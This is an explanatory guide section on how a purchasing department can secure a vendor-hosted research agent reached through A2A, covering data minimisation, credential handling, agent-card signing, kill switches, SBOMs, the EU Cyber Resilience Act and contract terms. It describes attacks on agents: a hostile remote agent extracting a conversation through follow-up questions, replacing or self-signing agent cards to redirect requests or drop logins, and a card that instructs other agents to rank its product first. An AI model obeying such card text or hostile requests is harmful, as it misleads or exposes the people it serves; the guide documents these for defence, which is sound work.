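Suppose the vendor stops selling the research agent as a program and offers it only as an online service, which the purchasing department's orchestrator reaches through A2A. The department can no longer scan the agent, patch it or put it in a sandbox, because the software runs on the vendor's machines. About one in six active servers in the official MCP registry already works this way.

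The department still controls what it sends, which answers it accepts and when it stops using the service. For everything else, it relies on what the vendor discloses, which depends on the contract and the law.

### What to send

Sending less data is the most reliable protection, because the department can't control what happens to data on the vendor's machines. A supplier search needs the supplier's name and country, but not the contracts, the order size or the reason for the check. The orchestrator should send only a fixed form and refuse follow-up questions. In Unit 42's demonstration, a hostile remote agent used such questions to extract a user's conversation.

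The hosted agent also shouldn't hold the department's database token. The orchestrator can search the company database itself and use the vendor only for web research. If a remote agent needs a credential, the credential should be valid for one task and expire soon afterwards.

A remote agent can also ask for more authority during a task. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide published by the Agentic AI Foundation, Ghumare (2026) explains that an agent can pause a task until it receives a credential or an approval. If several agents pass the credential along in their messages, each of them can read it, so Ghumare recommends sending it through a separate channel. The department could simply have the orchestrator refuse all such requests and alert an employee.

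### Agent cards and their signatures

An orchestrator that uses A2A first fetches the remote agent's card, a machine-readable file often kept at a standard address on the supplier's website. The card describes the agent's skills and lists the addresses to call and the login methods to use. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent framework AG2, warns that someone who alters the card can redirect requests to another machine or remove the login requirement.

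A supplier can sign the card to prevent this.

1. The supplier's software arranges the card's contents in a standard order with standard spacing, so that the same card always produces the same bytes.
2. It signs the result with a private key. The signature can include the web address of the matching public key.
3. The orchestrator's software arranges the card in the same way, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

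The A2A specification makes signing agent cards optional and, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), only recommends that clients verify signatures when a card has them. An attacker could get around verification by publishing a replacement card with no signature, or by signing it with their own key and giving that key's address. The department should therefore get the vendor's public key when it signs the contract and accept only cards signed with that key.

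A correctly signed card can still contain misleading text. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two reviewers classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card told other agents that its product "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tools, which is closer to aggressive advertising than to a break-in. The reviewers read only the cards, so these figures don't show how the agents behave. The survey also missed cards that suppliers share privately.

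The study tested nine language models as card checkers. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and 14 of the 282 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28, but also almost half of the benign ones. A checker like this could help an orchestrator that chooses among unfamiliar agents. But the purchasing department uses one agent from a known vendor, so an employee can read the card once and save a copy. The orchestrator can then stop if the card changes.

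The connection needs a separate check because an ordinary encrypted web connection proves only the server's identity, and the client then usually logs in with a token that a thief could reuse. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity with certificates before exchanging any messages. They also propose a blockchain register of agent identities, which seems excessive for a department with one supplier.

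### Checking answers and noticing changes

The department can check the hosted agent's reports in the same way as those that came out of the sandbox.

Changes to the agent are harder to detect. There is no file to pin, so the vendor could replace the language model or the web-page library without changing the signed card. The department can use the agent to search every day for a few suppliers whose records it knows and compare the results with saved ones. An unexpected difference would be a reason to ask the vendor what it changed. This test is much better at revealing a new model than an unpatched library, because an agent usually gives the same answers whether or not the library has been patched.

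### Cutting off the agent

A2A includes a command to cancel a task, but the vendor's server has to carry it out, so the department also needs its own switch that stops new requests, blocks the vendor's addresses at the proxy and revokes any credentials. The switch should also make the orchestrator reject late results, because A2A lets a remote agent deliver the result of a long task to a web address the client registered earlier.

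Cancelling an agent's certificate may not cut it off immediately. In the design by Budzyn and colleagues, a cancelled agent can't renew its short-lived certificate, but the current one keeps working until it expires unless the other side checks the register at each connection. Even a fast cut-off won't recover data that the vendor already has. The department should practise the whole cut-off procedure on a harmless task and time it.

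### Why an SBOM for a hosted service goes stale

CISA acknowledges that its rule that every release needs a new SBOM is difficult to follow for hosted software. Suppliers change hosted software so often that a new SBOM each time could overwhelm both them and their customers, and CISA thinks that how often SBOMs are delivered may need to be specified further. Responsibility for security is also divided between the supplier and the customer, which may limit what a customer can do with an SBOM.

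If the vendor updated the research agent three times a day but sent an SBOM once every 30 days, the department's copy would be 45 releases behind on average, and 90 behind just before the next one arrived. Searching that copy for a library named in a new CVE record could miss one the vendor had since added or report one it had since removed.

CISA suggests that suppliers provide snapshots through an API, so that the department could fetch the current list whenever it needed it. This would probably be fairly easy for the vendor, because hosted services usually run in containers whose contents the supplier specifies exactly. The vendor should also keep dated copies of old lists.

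For a hosted agent, a VEX statement issued promptly may be more useful than the list. The department can't install a fix, so it mainly needs to know whether the service is affected and whether to stop using it. The vendor should also give the dates when the flaw entered and left the service, so the department can decide which old reports to recheck.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the European Union's main law on what suppliers must disclose. It applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Its duties take effect in stages.

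| Date | What manufacturers must do |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, and inform affected users |
| 11 December 2027 | Draw up an SBOM, fix vulnerabilities without delay, and supply products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities |

So in December 2026, manufacturers have to report attacks but don't yet have to draw up an SBOM. The reporting duties also cover products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026). The other duties won't apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date.

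The 2027 rules would address both weaknesses in the installed version of the research agent, its old library and its open control page. The vendor would also have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Where technically feasible, it would have to release security fixes separately from new features, so customers could more easily install the fixes quickly and delay the new features.

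#### Reporting

A manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning about an exploited vulnerability to the national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. By the 72-hour mark it must also send a more detailed notification. Once a fix or workaround is available, it has 14 days to submit its final report.

SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), written by a security consultancy, explains that the reporting period begins only when the manufacturer is reasonably certain that attackers are exploiting the flaw in its own product. A new CVE record isn't enough. If the web-page library's flaw became public on a Monday, the research agent's vendor might have nothing to report that week. The reporting platform, which opened on 11 September, doesn't yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's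 *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The manufacturer therefore needs its own records to show whether it met the deadline.

The manufacturer must send the 24-hour warning to the authorities. It must also inform affected users, but the Act doesn't specify a number of hours for doing so, so a customer who wants a firm deadline needs to put one in the contract.

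#### Who receives the SBOM

The Act requires the SBOM to cover at least the top-level dependencies, which is much less than the complete list that CISA recommends. Market surveillance authorities can demand the SBOM when they need it to check compliance, but manufacturers may choose whether to give it to customers. Even after December 2027, the purchasing department will therefore have no automatic right to the SBOM, though the Act lets any buyer set stricter requirements for what it buys.

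#### Hosted services

The Act reaches only some hosted agents. The European Commission published guidance on 27 July 2026, which is not legally binding but shows how it reads the law. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, software that runs remotely for users to access is generally outside the Act. The Act does cover a remote service that forms part of a product. SCHUTZWERK lists three conditions, all of which must apply:

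- the service processes data at a distance;
- the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it;
- the product's manufacturer designed and developed the service's software, or was responsible for its development.

Whether the Act covers the research agent therefore depends largely on how the vendor delivers it, even though the agent and its flaws could be identical in each case. If the department installs the vendor's desktop program and that program sends searches to the vendor's own servers, the Act probably covers both. If the orchestrator only calls the vendor's service through A2A and the department installs nothing, the Act probably doesn't cover the service.

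A general-purpose service from another company, such as online storage, normally fails the third condition. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE had asked the Commission to exclude such services explicitly in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025). The final guidance seems to give the industry much of what it wanted, but a manufacturer still has to assess each service and manage the risk of depending on it. The same reasoning probably applies to a language model that the vendor rents from another company.

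Hosted services outside the Act may come under another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, which covers how medium-sized and larger cloud providers manage security risks across the company. A small start-up that hosts one agent could fall outside both laws.

#### Open-source components

A volunteer who publishes a free MCP server and makes no money from it has no duties under the Act. A foundation or company that supports open-source software intended for commercial use may count as a "steward", with lighter duties than a manufacturer. According to Orrick, a company that offers both a free and a paid version of the same software is a steward for the free version.

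A manufacturer that builds the free server into a commercial product has more responsibility. It must take care that the component doesn't weaken the product. If it finds a vulnerability in the component, it must tell the maintainers, fix the problem in its own product and share any code it wrote for the fix. An operator who downloads the free server directly has no manufacturer with these duties to rely on.

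#### The AI Act and the United States

Some products are covered by the Cyber Resilience Act and also classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Such a product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. This doesn't cover the AI Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness. The Commission may publish more guidance on how the two laws apply together.

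In the United States, CISA's minimum elements for SBOMs create no new legal requirements. CISA advises organisations to request SBOMs and to set terms in contracts for delivering and updating them. Whether a supplier owes a federal agency an SBOM therefore depends on the contract and the applicable procurement rules.

### Should suppliers share their lists?

A supplier can reasonably object that a list of components helps attackers, because anyone with the list could immediately see whether the service contains a library with a newly published flaw. This objection is stronger for hosted agents than for installed ones, because an attacker can often unpack an installed program and find its libraries without a list. Suppliers may also want to protect trade secrets, since an AIBOM could reveal to competitors which model an agent uses and where its data comes from.

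Buyers can reply that secrecy protects a vulnerable service only briefly, because an attacker can try a new exploit against every service that might be affected without seeing a bill of materials. Without it, customers can't tell whether to stop sending data to the service. A supplier that can't produce a bill of materials may also not know what its own service contains.

Under the European Union's compromise, manufacturers must make a bill of materials and authorities can see it, but customers may not be able to. CISA favours more disclosure. It accepts access controls but wants suppliers who withhold security information to give customers a way to ask about it.

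The buyers have the better argument on package names and versions. They need them to respond to a new flaw, and the names and versions reveal little about what makes an agent commercially valuable. The case for disclosing full prompts is weaker, since a hash is enough to show that a prompt has changed. A supplier with hundreds of customers should assume that its package list will eventually leak, even if every customer signs a confidentiality agreement, and should patch quickly enough that the leak does little harm. A supplier that still refuses to share the list could answer questions about particular packages within a day, which would give customers most of the benefit.

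### Terms to ask for

*Law at the Speed of AI* points out that A2A standardises messages between agents from different organisations but leaves those organisations to settle their legal relationship. The department therefore needs a contract to cover what the protocol and the law do not. The deadlines below are suggestions.

| Subject | What the vendor agrees to | How the department can check |
|---|---|---|
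| SBOM and AIBOM | Current lists on request, and dated copies for the past year | Request a sample before signing, and look for missing transitive dependencies |
| VEX | A statement within one working day of a question about a CVE | Ask about an old flaw in a listed package |
| Patches | Exploited flaws fixed within two days, or the service suspended; other serious flaws fixed within 30 days | Compare dated SBOMs with the CVE records |
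| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours, including which customer data and credentials were exposed | Agree on a contact and run a drill |
| Changes | 14 days' notice of a new model, tool or subcontractor; same-day notice of urgent security fixes | Compare notices with the daily test searches |
| Audit evidence | A yearly independent security test that covers the hosted agent | Read the scope and check that the vendor fixed the findings |
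| Ending the service | Deletion of the department's data within 30 days | Ask for written confirmation, including for backups |

The sample SBOM is worth requesting because a vendor might pass on a valid but empty file from its generator without noticing. The audit report's scope also needs checking, since the report may cover the vendor's office network but not the agent.

A small customer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but it can still use the vendor's answers to decide what information to give the agent. If the vendor won't provide an SBOM or promise to report incidents, the department could limit the agent to searches of public information about suppliers whose names aren't sensitive. If the vendor also won't give notice of model changes, an employee should check every report before the department relies on it, and searching by hand may then be cheaper.
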